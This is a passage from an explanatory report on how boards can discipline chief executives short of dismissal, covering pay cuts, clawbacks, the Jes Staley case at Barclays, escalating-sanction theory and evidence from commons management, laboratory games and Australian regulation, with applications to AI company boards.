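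After a pay cut, chief executives did more "earnings management", which means making reported profits look better than the business's underlying performance. This can involve accounting estimates, such as assuming that more customers will pay their debts, or business decisions, such as cancelling research to save money this year. Profits and share returns improved the following year, but only at companies where earnings management stayed low. Where it was high, later performance got worse. Earnings management increased more where the chief executive had more power over the board, and less where committed institutional investors watched closely.

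Lobo and colleagues suggest that some boards and chief executives have a tacit understanding that the chief executive will accept a pay cut to placate shareholders, and the board will restore the pay once reported profits rise, without looking closely at how they rose. This is conjecture, but investors do seem warier after a cut. The American Accounting Association's *CEO Pay Cuts and Investors' Perceptions of Earnings Quality* estimates that share prices respond 4.6% less to reported earnings after a cut.

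Some announced pay cuts barely reduce what an executive earns. *Restructuring Executive Pay to Mitigate Stakeholder Outrage During the Pandemic* (2022) describes 330 chief executives who accepted salary cuts averaging 18.6% in 2020, but whose total pay was not significantly lower on average. Those cuts were gestures of solidarity rather than punishments, but a board could hide a weak penalty the same way, by cutting salary and granting more stock.

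Like the research on the chair, these studies measured results rather than honesty. If a board cuts a chief executive's pay for hiding that safety tests were missing, then restores it when profits recover, it gives the executive another reason to skip tests.

### Clawbacks and the behaviour that triggers them

A clawback takes back pay the company has already awarded, rather than cutting future pay. US law has two main clawback rules for listed companies, and both require a restatement, a correction of published accounts.

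The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets the SEC recover bonuses from the chief executive and chief financial officer if misconduct caused the company to restate its accounts. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, note that the SEC rarely used this power, probably because it had limited resources and misconduct is hard to prove. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore made boards responsible for recovery and dropped the need to show fault. Under the detailed rule, which the SEC finished in 2022, a listed company must generally recover the incentive pay that executives would not have received on the corrected figures, even if the error was somebody else's honest mistake.

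The mandatory rule is therefore too broad and too narrow for disciplining a leader. It can require a company to recover pay from an executive who did nothing wrong, which one SEC commissioner considered unfair. It does not cover a chief executive's lie to the board about a safety test, because the lie does not make the accounts wrong. To recover pay for such a lie, a company needs a voluntary policy that names the misconduct. The policy must normally be part of the executive's contract or the terms of the award, since a board cannot simply decide afterwards to take the money back.

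Between 2005 and 2009, before Dodd-Frank, the number of industrial companies with voluntary clawbacks in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, rose from 19 to 444. Most research on the effects of clawbacks concerns misstated accounts rather than other misconduct. Chan and colleagues matched 236 of the companies that had clawbacks with similar companies that did not, and compared how the two groups changed.

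To raise reported earnings, executives at companies with clawbacks relied less on aggressive accounting estimates, which can lead to a restatement, and more on cutting research, advertising and similar spending, which auditors seldom challenge. Total earnings management did not fall and may have risen slightly. The shift was concentrated in fast-growing companies and those whose investors traded frequently, where managers were under the most pressure to meet short-term targets. Companies that cut such spending had higher profits and share returns for a while, but the gains had disappeared after three years.

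The matching makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, although boards that adopt clawbacks may still differ from other boards in ways the data do not show. The evidence suggests that executives respond to the event that costs them money. Fewer restatements may not mean fewer errors, since managers with a clawback have a reason not to admit them. Similarly, if an AI company cancelled bonuses whenever managers formally recorded a safety incident, they might record a serious failure as a minor bug. A finding by independent reviewers would be a safer trigger for cancelling bonuses because managers have less control over it.

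Boards can also withhold pay more easily than they can recover it. If shares are due to reach an executive over five years, the board can cancel those it has not yet released. Once the executive has sold the shares and spent the proceeds, the company may have to sue to get the money back.

### Jes Staley at Barclays

Barclays, a British bank, reprimanded its chief executive, Jes Staley, cut his bonus and kept him in office. In June 2016 a director received an anonymous letter about the hiring of a senior employee. The writer claimed to represent a shareholder and also questioned how Staley had dealt with concerns about that person at a previous employer.

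The *Final Notice* (2018), the formal decision of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out what happened next. Staley thought the allegations were false and malicious, and that they came from someone outside the bank. On 28 June he told Barclays' security staff to find out who had written the letter. The next day senior colleagues advised him to stop, and he did. On 8 July the compliance team told him that the claims about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing, and he restarted the search without telling the team.

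Security never identified the author. Barclays' board learned of the search early in 2017. That April it said, in a statement reproduced by Mondo Visione, that it would issue Staley a formal written reprimand and make a "very significant compensation adjustment". It left the amount open until the regulators had finished. It also commissioned independent reviews of the bank's whistleblowing programme and other controls. Staley apologised to the board. The chairman, John McFarlane, cited an "otherwise exemplary record" and said Staley had the board's "unanimous confidence", as Board Agenda reported. Staff who read both the reprimand and the praise could reasonably have concluded that the reprimand did not count for much.

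In May 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Staley a combined £642,430. Each set its fine at 10% of his relevant annual income, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he had lacked integrity. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Regulators Fine Barclays' CEO for Errors of Judgement* (2018) notes that the regulators could have imposed harsher sanctions, possibly including his removal. Barclays also cut his 2016 bonus by £500,000, according to MinterEllison's *First case brought by the FCA and PRA under the SM&CR* (2018). The fines and the bonus cut totalled about £1.14 million, roughly a quarter of the £4.5 million annual pay reported by Personnel Today.

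The regulators also made Barclays report to them every year until the end of 2020 on how it handled whistleblowing. The reports had to disclose any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and designated senior people had to vouch personally for the whistleblowing system.

The second case concerned Staley's friendship with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2019, the year after the fine, Staley approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA saying that the two were not close and had last been in contact well before he joined the bank. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) says that Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends in emails, and that they were in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment. Staley left in 2021 after the FCA reached preliminary conclusions. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban him from senior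 roles in finance and fine him £1.8 million.

Staley challenged the decision at the Upper Tribunal. His lawyers said he "never attempted to conceal his relationship with Mr Epstein", according to The Independent's *Ex-Barclays chief loses bid to overturn ban over Epstein ties* (2025). In June 2025 the tribunal unanimously upheld the ban, finding that he had acted recklessly and without integrity, had a clear motive for playing down the friendship and had shown no remorse. It reduced the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had since withheld deferred shares he might otherwise have received. Eastern Eye's *Barclays' Venkatakrishnan 'deeply dismayed' by Epstein revelations* reports that he forfeited about £18 million in pay and bonuses in total.

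The 2018 sanctions may have achieved their narrowest aim, which was to stop Staley from pursuing another whistleblower. The FCA's second case did not accuse him of doing so. But he would have found that hard to do unnoticed while Barclays had to report every attempt, so the monitoring may have done more than the fine to prevent it.

The sanctions did not make him candid with the regulator the following year. Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management roles* (2025) reports the tribunal's view that, having been investigated before, he should have been especially careful about the letter's wording. The earlier case therefore made his conduct harder to excuse. But the two breaches were quite different. In 2018 the regulators told him that he had been careless about a conflict of interest, and a person can learn that lesson without applying it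 to questions about a friendship.

The stakes were different too. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025), the judge said Staley could either disclose the whole relationship and risk his career, or risk misleading the regulator. The tribunal found that he had no reason at the time to expect the emails to emerge. A penalty of a quarter of a year's pay is a weak deterrent for someone who believes that he will lose his job if he tells the truth and that a false account will probably go unnoticed.

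If Barclays had dismissed Staley in 2017, he could not have approved the 2019 letter, but he would have lost his job for conduct that two regulators judged careless rather than dishonest. The £18 million penalty was far heavier than the first but came too late to influence how he ran Barclays, though other bank chief executives may have taken notice.

### Leaders with almost no salary or a very large stake

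Sam Altman earned a salary of $66,000 from OpenAI in 2024 and held no direct equity in the company as of April 2026, according to Business Today. He told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I'm doing this because I love it." A 46% pay cut, the average in the study by Gao and colleagues, would cost him about $30,000, which is trivial next to his investment in Helion. A clawback would also recover little.

OpenAI's directors could give Altman pay that they can withhold, such as shares that he would receive over several years and lose if an independent review found that he had misled the board. But the shares would also give him a larger personal interest in OpenAI's profits, which is an odd way to restrain someone the directors suspect of putting growth ahead of safety.

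OpenAI's board could also make a ban on new outside investments a condition of Sam Altman's job. Boards of listed companies typically restrict their top executives' outside investments. Altman has pledged shares in start-ups as security for a line of credit with JPMorgan and used it to make further investments, so a ban would probably cost him far more than losing his salary. It would also limit future conflicts of interest.

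A reprimand works by harming a chief executive's reputation, so Altman's low pay does not weaken it. The Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI shareholders have privately questioned whether he should lead the company through a stock market listing. A published reprimand describing specific conduct would give them firmer evidence than rumour to judge him by. It would have less effect if the chair praised him in the same announcement, as McFarlane did with Staley.

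A board can usually take away only a small part of the wealth of a founder with a very large shareholding. If a founder owns $10 billion of stock, cancelling a $5 million bonus costs them the equivalent of 0.05% of the value of those shares. The board normally cannot take back the shares, because the founder owns them outright. But in the study by Larcker and Tayan, share prices fell by an average of 3.1% relative to the market around the first news of misconduct. Such a fall would cost this founder $310 million.

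The board does not control that loss, and other shareholders suffer it too. It is also an unreliable punishment, since shares in 11 of the 38 companies beat the market when the story broke. A founder who fears such a fall has a strong reason to keep the misconduct secret. Gao and colleagues found that poorly performing chief executives were less likely to be dismissed if they owned more of the company. Boards may therefore be relying on pay cuts most often for the chief executives who will feel them least.

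## When does an intermediate response work better than removal, and when worse?

The choice between a lesser sanction and dismissal depends on how much each would harm the company, how likely the directors are to notice the next breach, and how the leader could retaliate against them. Most of the relevant theory comes from economists who studied criminal punishment and scholars of how regulators deal with companies. It needs some adjusting for a boardroom because a chief executive, unlike a thief or a factory owner, can sometimes remove the people who impose the punishment.

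### Marginal deterrence

If every offence carries the same severe penalty, an offender has no reason to stop at a minor one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gave the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars and "had just as well take $5,000". Marginal deterrence is the principle that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that the thief faces a lighter penalty for taking less. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the idea to the eighteenth-century writers Beccaria and Bentham. Their example is a kidnapper, who needs a reason not to kill the victim as well.

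A chief executive who expects to be fired for any lie to the board is in a similar position. After one small lie, a bigger lie to cover it up carries no extra penalty. If small lies led to a reprimand and large ones to dismissal, the chief executive would have a reason to stop, and perhaps to own up.

Polinsky and Shavell show how a lighter penalty can encourage confession. Suppose the fine for a violation is $1,000 and the authorities catch one violator in ten, so a violator can expect to lose $100. If people who report themselves pay $99, they will come forward, and the rule deters almost as well as before. A board can't set penalties that precisely, but it can respond more leniently to a breach the chief executive discloses than to one it discovers. Jes Staley had no such incentive in 2019, when a full account of his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein might have ended his career at Barclays.

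A drawback of lighter penalties is that, for small offences, they may have to be so low that people commit those offences freely. If a first false statement to the board never brings more than a reprimand, some chief executives will decide that one is worth making. Stigler still favoured light penalties for first offenders, since they may have offended almost by accident and be very unlikely to reoffend. That reasoning fits a chief executive who forgot to list a shareholding much better than one who altered a safety report.

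### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes that regulators begin with persuasion and escalate if it fails. In one of its examples, the regulator moves from persuasion to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent revocation. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. A regulator should also become friendly again once the company complies, a strategy known as tit for tat.

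The argument for trying persuasion first is based partly on Braithwaite's observation of nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He found that managers sometimes cared mainly about money and sometimes about doing the right thing, and that the same person could change from one month to the next. Threats antagonise a manager who wants to comply, while endless patience encourages one who cares mainly about money to cheat. A regulator rarely knows in advance which kind it is dealing with, so it tries persuasion and watches what happens. Friendly inspectors also learn more, because staff take them aside and point out problems, and they can use that information if they have to get tough later.

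A drastic sanction is a weak threat when it is the only one available, because everyone knows the regulator will hardly ever use it. Ayres and Braithwaite mention regulators whose only real power is to take a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for any ordinary offence. A board that can only dismiss its chief executive has much the same problem.

But they also think the gentle steps work only if severe ones can follow. If penalties never rise, a company can save money by stalling and negotiating. A chief executive could similarly spend six months discussing the wording of a new reporting rule. Uber's directors had this problem with Travis Kalanick, whose voting power meant they could not credibly threaten to dismiss him.

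The book offers little evidence for this claim. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and a colleague identified a group that almost never used its enormous powers, such as the power to close a business. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns", but acknowledge that they could not tell from the data whether these agencies achieved their goals any better than others. Some may have left their powers unused because they were timid or too close to the industry.

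A more severe last resort is not always better, either. Braithwaite (2014) argues in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* that the claims of responsive regulatory theory are false in some settings where the last resort is violent. Boards don't use violence, but a chief executive who faces removal will fight harder than one who faces losing a bonus.

### Should a second breach cost more than the first?

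Economists have found it surprisingly hard to justify heavier penalties for repeat offenders. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the ordinary penalty already deters people as well as it should, raising it for repeat offenders will deter them too much. The case for escalation therefore depends on the ordinary penalty being too weak. They think it often is, because catching offenders is expensive and societies settle for less than full deterrence.

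Where penalties are too weak, a heavier penalty for a repeat offence can also discourage the first one. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) reason in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* that someone considering a first offence will realise that a conviction would increase the penalty for any later offence. A written reprimand can work this way, but only if future directors can find it and are willing to act on it.

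The enforcer also learns about the offender from repeated offenses. Stigler compares setting a penalty to statistical inference, in which each observation improves the estimate of a person's lasting tendency to offend. One misleading answer to the board might be carelessness, but a third on the same subject probably isn't.

Other models give less consistent results. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, considered four cases that differed in what people gained from offending. Heavier penalties for repeat offenders could be best in one case and lighter ones in another, but the penalty should stay the same in the other two. Miceli (2013), in *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, finds that escalation can be the cheapest policy if the enforcer does not know how much the offender gains. Directors seldom know what a chief executive gains from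 a lie, but if the lies continue after a reprimand, they know that the gain outweighs the reprimand. Mungan adds that heavier penalties can make sense if offenders learn to avoid detection. For example, a chief executive caught through an email may well use the phone next time.

If the directors conclude that no penalty they can impose will be enough to deter the leader, they need to remove the leader's opportunity to do harm, which economists call incapacitation. In Polinsky and Shavell's simplest model, where punishment does not deter, the state should keep an offender in prison as long as the harm he would do outside exceeds the cost of keeping him there. A board can apply the same test to a restriction on a chief executive by asking whether the harm it prevents still exceeds the delay and extra work it causes.

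### A worked example

In an invented example with arbitrary units, a chief executive gains 5 from each breach, such as skipping a safety test, and the organisation loses 10. The organisation would lose 100 by dismissing the chief executive, because staff would leave and investors would be alarmed. If dismissal is the only tool, the directors would have to accept a loss of 100 to prevent a loss of 10, so they tolerate a single breach, and the chief executive can predict that they will.

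Now suppose the board can impose a sanction that leaves the chief executive worse off by 8 and the board worse off by 2 in time and friction. Stigler's first approximation of the expected punishment is the penalty multiplied by the probability of receiving it. If the board detects 80% of breaches, the chief executive's expected loss from each is 6.4, which is more than the gain of 5, so the sanction deters. If the board detects only half, the expected loss falls to 4 and the chief executive can expect to gain from a breach.

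The sanction deters only when the chance of detecting each breach exceeds 62.5%, even if someone commits several. Someone who commits three breaches at 50% detection has an 87.5% chance of being caught at least once, but would still gain 15 and lose only 12 on average. To deter that person, the board must catch more breaches or raise the penalty above 10.

Polinsky and Shavell note that people respond to the chance of detection they perceive, which may differ from the real one. An auditor who checks every test record will not deter a chief executive who believes that nobody reads them. The board therefore benefits from telling the chief executive about the checks, even if it keeps their timing secret.

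### The problem of warning the leader

A sanctioned chief executive also learns that the directors are unhappy and has time to lobby shareholders, rally staff or recruit allies on the board. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the chief executive uses the warning to unseat the directors, and that this would do the organisation 100 units of harm, since nobody would be left to check the chief executive's conduct. The expected harm from the sanction rises from 2 to 12, which is more than the 10 the board avoids by preventing one breach.

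| Chance that the leader unseats the board | Expected cost of the sanction | Breaches it must prevent to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 |
| 5% | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | 12 | 2 |
| 30% | 32 | 4 |
| 60% | 62 | 7 |

A sanction that permanently changed the chief executive's conduct might be worth imposing even at a 30% risk. But if a sanction would only prevent the next breach, a 10% risk is enough to stop the directors from imposing it. A chief executive who understands this has no reason to fear the sanction, so the breaches continue.

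Each breach leads the directors to expect more. Once they expect more than ten, the likely losses exceed 100 and dismissal becomes worthwhile. They prepare in secret because the chief executive, if warned, might unseat them first. They therefore tolerate breaches for a long time and then dismiss the chief executive suddenly, even though each decision was defensible. OpenAI's directors gave fear of a counter-attack as a reason for their secrecy in 2023, which fits this pattern but doesn't explain why they had waited so long.

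Directors' own interests can lead them to tolerate breaches for longer. They lose their seats if they challenge the chief executive and fail, while much of the harm from a breach may fall on customers or the public. A director who cares about keeping the seat will therefore tolerate more than the organisation should.

The table also shows that small changes in the risk matter a lot. If the directors' chance of being unseated fell from 10% to 5%, the loss from the sanction would be 7, and it would be worthwhile again for a single breach. Protecting the directors who impose a sanction may therefore do more good than making the sanction harsher.

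Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to give plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step, because this makes them look fair as well as tough. The advice is sound for a regulator whom the company cannot dismiss, but the same warning can be dangerous for a board. They recognise that a regulator with great powers it seldom uses may lose in court or have to give in politically the first time it tries to use them. Most boards have never dismissed their present chief executive, so they face similar uncertainty.

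### When should a board skip the early steps?

A board has good reason to start with a stronger response if the harm would be irreversible, if a warning would lead to concealment, if the leader can retaliate, or if the directors depend on the leader for information. That response can be temporary leave or the loss of a particular power rather than dismissal.

Irreversible harm is a strong argument for an immediate restriction and a weaker one for removal. Trying persuasion first shows the board how a chief executive responds, but the board bears the loss if persuasion fails. When each breach causes a loss of 10, the board loses little by trying. If the next breach would cause a loss of 1,000 and there is a 20% chance that the chief executive ignores a reprimand, the expected loss is 200, which is twice the loss from dismissal. But if the danger lies in one kind of decision, such as releasing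 a new model, the board could take over that decision at a loss of perhaps 20.

If the chief executive reacts to a first warning by no longer writing things down, the chance of detection could fall from 80% to 50%, and the sanction in the example would no longer deter. A board that can't secure the documents without alerting the chief executive may have to impose leave on the day it secures them.

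When a leader can retaliate, a severe measure helps only if it takes effect before the leader can respond. Suspending a chief executive's access to company systems may prevent interference with an inquiry. But neither that nor dismissal takes away the votes of someone who controls the shares, so starting with dismissal may only provoke the same fight sooner. Immediate dismissal also didn't protect OpenAI's directors from a leader whose power came from staff and investors.

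The directors can sometimes reduce the risk by giving the leader a reason to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite note that an offender may accept a short, unpleasant penalty to avoid a worse one, which lets the regulator punish with far fewer resources. The US Securities and Exchange Commission used this approach when it persuaded firms such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers who reported publicly on their misconduct. A board could likewise let a chief executive choose either to accept leave and an independent review or to face an immediate vote on dismissal. The offer would need to expire within hours, because a week would give the chief executive time to organise a revolt.

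If the directors learn of most problems from the chief executive, a sanction may cut off their main source of information. The 80% detection rate would then fall just when they needed it, which is a reason to first get direct access to staff or audit the records. The directors lose less by upsetting the chief executive if they already have evidence that his or her reports are false.

Ayres and Braithwaite mention two further situations in which persuasion may fail. One is a single encounter, where the offender will never deal with the regulator again. A board normally deals with its chief executive for years, but a chief executive who plans to leave soon, or who faces one decision worth more than the rest of the job, may behave as if this were a single encounter. The other is an offender who resists even when resistance is self-defeating. Fines won't deter such a person, so Ayres and Braithwaite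 recommend sanctions that take away the ability to do harm.

Some regulators start strict and then relax. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes an "inversed" pyramid that regulators used for new energy efficiency requirements. They became more flexible once they knew the firms' behavior, plans and willingness to comply. A board that has just discovered a serious deception could do the same by immediately taking over release decisions and returning them in stages.

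### Does starting gently favour powerful offenders?

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that many academics, from conservative economists to radical criminologists, saw regulators' preference for persuasion as a sign of capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry. The objection applies easily to companies. A junior employee who misled the board would probably lose the job within days, while a chief executive might get a conversation, then a letter, then a review, with time between steps to hire lawyers and find allies.

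Ayres and Braithwaite accept much of this. They say that profit-seekers will exploit a policy of pure persuasion, and that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture and corruption. The Australian agencies were more likely to avoid prosecution if they supervised few companies in a single industry, if the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and if many inspectors had worked in the industry. A board supervises one chief executive, often for years, and many directors have been executives themselves. This evidence suggests that boards are likely to be lenient whether or not leniency works.

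Interpretations differ on whether the theory requires such gentleness. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* says that enforcement under the pyramid "always begins at the bottom". But John Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, an overview on his own website, describes a presumption in favour of trying milder strategies until they fail. The 1992 book likewise says that the best strategy depends on context, regulatory culture and history. Strong evidence can override a presumption, so a board that knows its chief executive has destroyed documents need not begin with a friendly talk.

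This is a good answer to the charge that the pyramid is too rigid, but it doesn't deal with capture. Somebody has to decide when the presumption gives way, and directors close to the chief executive may never find the evidence strong enough. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture is to give public interest groups a role in regulation, so that the regulator and the company cannot settle everything between themselves. The nearest equivalent in an AI company would be a mission guardian that sees the record of complaints and sanctions. It would help less at OpenAI, because its two boards share members.

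A weak board can also seek outside help. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, observes that poorer countries mostly have less capacity to regulate and that a severe last resort is expensive. He has since promoted "networked escalation", in which a regulator that cannot control a powerful company by itself enlists other organisations. Directors facing a dominant founder could similarly turn to large investors, lenders or a government regulator. But each new ally might tell the founder, so the directors would have to seek help late enough to keep the matter quiet but early enough for the help to be useful.

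## What have experiments and field studies found about escalating sanctions?

Researchers have studied escalating penalties among farmers who share water, students in laboratories, regulated companies and offenders on probation. There seems to be no comparable test on chief executives, since the studies of those who had their pay cut or lost the position of board chair measured company results. The evidence from the other groups supports close monitoring and fair treatment more clearly than it supports escalation.

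### Small fines in Spain and Japan

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, identified eight features of communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without exhausting them. One is graduated sanctions. Users, or officials who answer to them, are likely to penalize anyone who breaks a rule, and the penalty depends on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

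Some of her best records come from eastern Spain. Around Valencia, farmers on a canal take water in turn, but nobody knows exactly when a turn will come, so a farmer whose crops are drying out may be tempted to open the gate early. The farmers elect an official called a syndic to run each canal, and ditch-riders patrol it. Disputes go to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral and rules immediately. The syndic of the canal involved takes no part in the decision.

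Castellón had a similar system, and its books of fines for 1443 and 1486 survive. Ostrom, drawing on a study by the historian Thomas Glick, counts 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought roughly two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The accuser kept a third of the fine. The rules allowed heavy fines, but officials charged a few pennies at most. They varied the amount with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means.

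In Castellón, two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book of fines again. Of the repeat offenders, 12% appeared more than five times. Ostrom estimates that the roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water. That makes 25,000 opportunities against some 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3%.

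A few pennies must have been worth much less than a crop, so the fines alone can't explain this restraint. Ostrom borrows the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance" from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers. People choose to obey as long as they believe that others obey and that cheats get caught. A farmer caught by a guard pays a little and loses some reputation, but he also learns that his neighbours would probably be caught too. A heavy fine on someone facing an emergency might only make that person resentful and less willing to follow the rules later.

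This explanation is plausible, but the fine books cannot confirm it, because irrigators in Castellón faced small fines and were also watched very closely. Guards imposed more than one fine a day, and Ostrom estimated that about a third of the irrigators dealt with a guard each year. The books don't show what the same farmers would have done under heavier fines or with fewer guards.

Drawing on Margaret McKean's research, Ostrom describes a fuller scale of penalties in three Japanese villages. Most of the villages hired "detectives" who patrolled the shared mountain land on horseback in pairs. For an occasional offence, a detective could demand cash and sake, which he kept. The village also confiscated the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay to get tools and horses back. This payment ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how quickly the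 offender made amends. The most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment, which the villages used only occasionally.

One incident resembles a board's difficulty with a powerful chief executive. A detective in the village of Hirano found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on land that was still closed. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the village headman had set the opening date too late. The village fined them but let them pay with a donation to the local school instead of the usual sake. In this way the village enforced the rule while conceding that the headman might have been wrong. The village may also have been favoring important people, and it could hardly have banished so many of its leading families.

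### A review of 77 later cases

Ostrom drew her eight features from institutions that had lasted, so she also needed evidence from institutions that had failed. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies published after her book. They took 77 cases of communities managing a shared resource from the more detailed studies. For each case, they recorded whether the community had succeeded and which of Ostrom's features it had, leaving a blank where the original study was unclear.

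Only 36 cases contained enough information about graduated sanctions. Of the 20 communities that had them, 13 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 16 without them. If graduated sanctions and success were unrelated, a link this strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time.

| Feature | Successes among communities with it | Successes among communities without it | Strength of association (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
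|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
| Quick, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.47 |
| Someone monitors users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |

Having monitors who answered to the users was much more strongly associated with success than having graduated sanctions. The comparison is rough because each row covers a different set of cases, and only ten communities lacked accountable monitors. But it suggests that a community should care more about whether its monitors answer to the users than about how quickly penalties rise.

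The review cannot show that graduated sanctions caused the successes. People who already trust each other may find it easier both to agree on fair penalties and to look after a forest. A forest's condition can also affect the use of sanctions, as Cox and colleagues note of Agrawal and Chhatre's study of 95 community forests in India. Forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards and imposed fines more often when a forest was already degraded.

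The review also doesn't separate communities that had fixed penalties from those that had none. Some of the apparent benefit of graduated sanctions may therefore come from having any sanctions at all, which makes the review less useful for choosing between rising and fixed penalties.

Graduated sanctions also do little if nobody applies them. Cox and colleagues cite Ghate and Nagendra's work on three forest communities in Maharashtra, India. All three had graduated sanctions in their rules, but only the successful one strictly enforced them.

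Other communities have managed with few penalties. In a district of Zimbabwe studied by Frances Cleaver, villagers preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement about water, and the village that seemed to manage its water best also cooperated on many other things. *Taking sanctioning seriously*, a study of European commons over several centuries, likewise found that communities did not always prefer to use sanctions to deal with people who took more than their share. A chief executive and a board may not need formal sanctions either, but only while they trust each other.

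### Laboratory games

An experimenter can give similar groups different rules and see what changes, which is very hard to do with villages. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had small groups share an artificial resource for real money. Each player gained by using more of it, but heavy use reduced everyone's earnings. Players in some groups could pay a fee to fine another player, some groups could talk before making their decisions, and some could do both.

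Players who could fine each other but not talk imposed so many fines that the cost cancelled out the gains from better behaviour. Talking helped considerably, even though players could go back on what they said. The groups that did best could talk and chose their own system of fines. They earned about 90% of the maximum possible after fees and fines.

The fines in this experiment did not rise automatically with each offence, so it is better evidence about agreement than about escalation. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) tested escalation more directly. It compared a graduated system, in which a player's punishment depended on their history of offences, with a strict one. It also varied whether players chose the system or the experimenters imposed it.

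Graduated sanctions were more effective than strict ones in the long term, according to *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning*, a summary on the research site collective-action.info. There was only partial evidence that chosen systems work better than imposed ones. The time frame matters for a board because a graduated penalty starts low and may take several offences to become severe. Players in a laboratory can go through many rounds in an afternoon, but a chief executive may face only a few decisions a year where there is enough to gain from lying.

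Letting players punish each other does not always increase cooperation. Much of the evidence that it does comes from simple games in which contributing one more unit always has the same private cost and benefit. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* used a more realistic game in which these amounts changed. The ability to punish did not increase cooperation or the yield of the resource, whether or not players could also talk. Talking and making informal agreements worked significantly better.

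This partly contradicts the 1992 result, where the best groups had both discussion and fines. The two experiments used different games, and the best groups in 1992 had chosen their system of fines. But neither experiment gives much support to punishment without discussion.

In most such games, players who are punished have little way to retaliate. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, let players take revenge on whoever had punished them. Many did, and contributions to the group fell. Players also punished those who had failed to punish others. This raised contributions, but by less than revenge lowered them. With five rounds of punishment and revenge, groups contributed less and ended up worse off than with one.

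That finding bears directly on boards, because a chief executive can often retaliate against directors. The result also gives some support to the idea that directors who let a breach pass may behave differently if someone holds them to account. But players in this game took revenge by reducing another player's earnings, which is much milder than losing a board seat.

### How Australian companies saw their regulator

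Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid is a theory about regulators and companies, so studies of regulation test it more directly than farming or laboratory games do. Much of the best-known evidence comes from a survey of 999 large Australian businesses between mid-2004 and mid-2005. The survey was about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the country's competition and consumer protection laws.

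Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, used the survey to reconstruct how the ACCC and the businesses reacted to each other during investigations. They distinguished the tit for tat that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend from "restorative justice", in which the regulator tries to repair the harm and the relationship, and treats the company with respect while disapproving of what it did.

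The studies found little evidence that tit for tat was happening. Where it did happen, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed companies' behaviour, but not their attitudes. The restorative approach had clearer effects, but on attitudes rather than behaviour.

A board needs to change both a chief executive's behaviour and their attitudes. Penalties and close checks can sometimes secure the right behaviour, but a chief executive makes many decisions that directors never see. Attitudes matter more in those decisions, as Jes Staley's second case at Barclays suggests.

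Because regulators seldom use tit for tat, escalating and relaxing in the way the theory recommends, the study also had few cases in which to observe its effects. Nielsen and Parker also relied on what companies said about the regulator, and managers might describe a reasonable demand as an overreaction or remember themselves as more cooperative than they were.

Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, used the same survey to ask whether a regulator's reputation makes a difference. Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC from 1995 to 2003, publicised enforcement cases aggressively because he believed this would win public support for the regulator and make companies afraid to break the law. Business critics complained of "trial by media" and said the ACCC treated small mistakes like serious offences. One lawyer told the researchers that suing a company over a minor breach had sometimes "positively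 deterred compliance".

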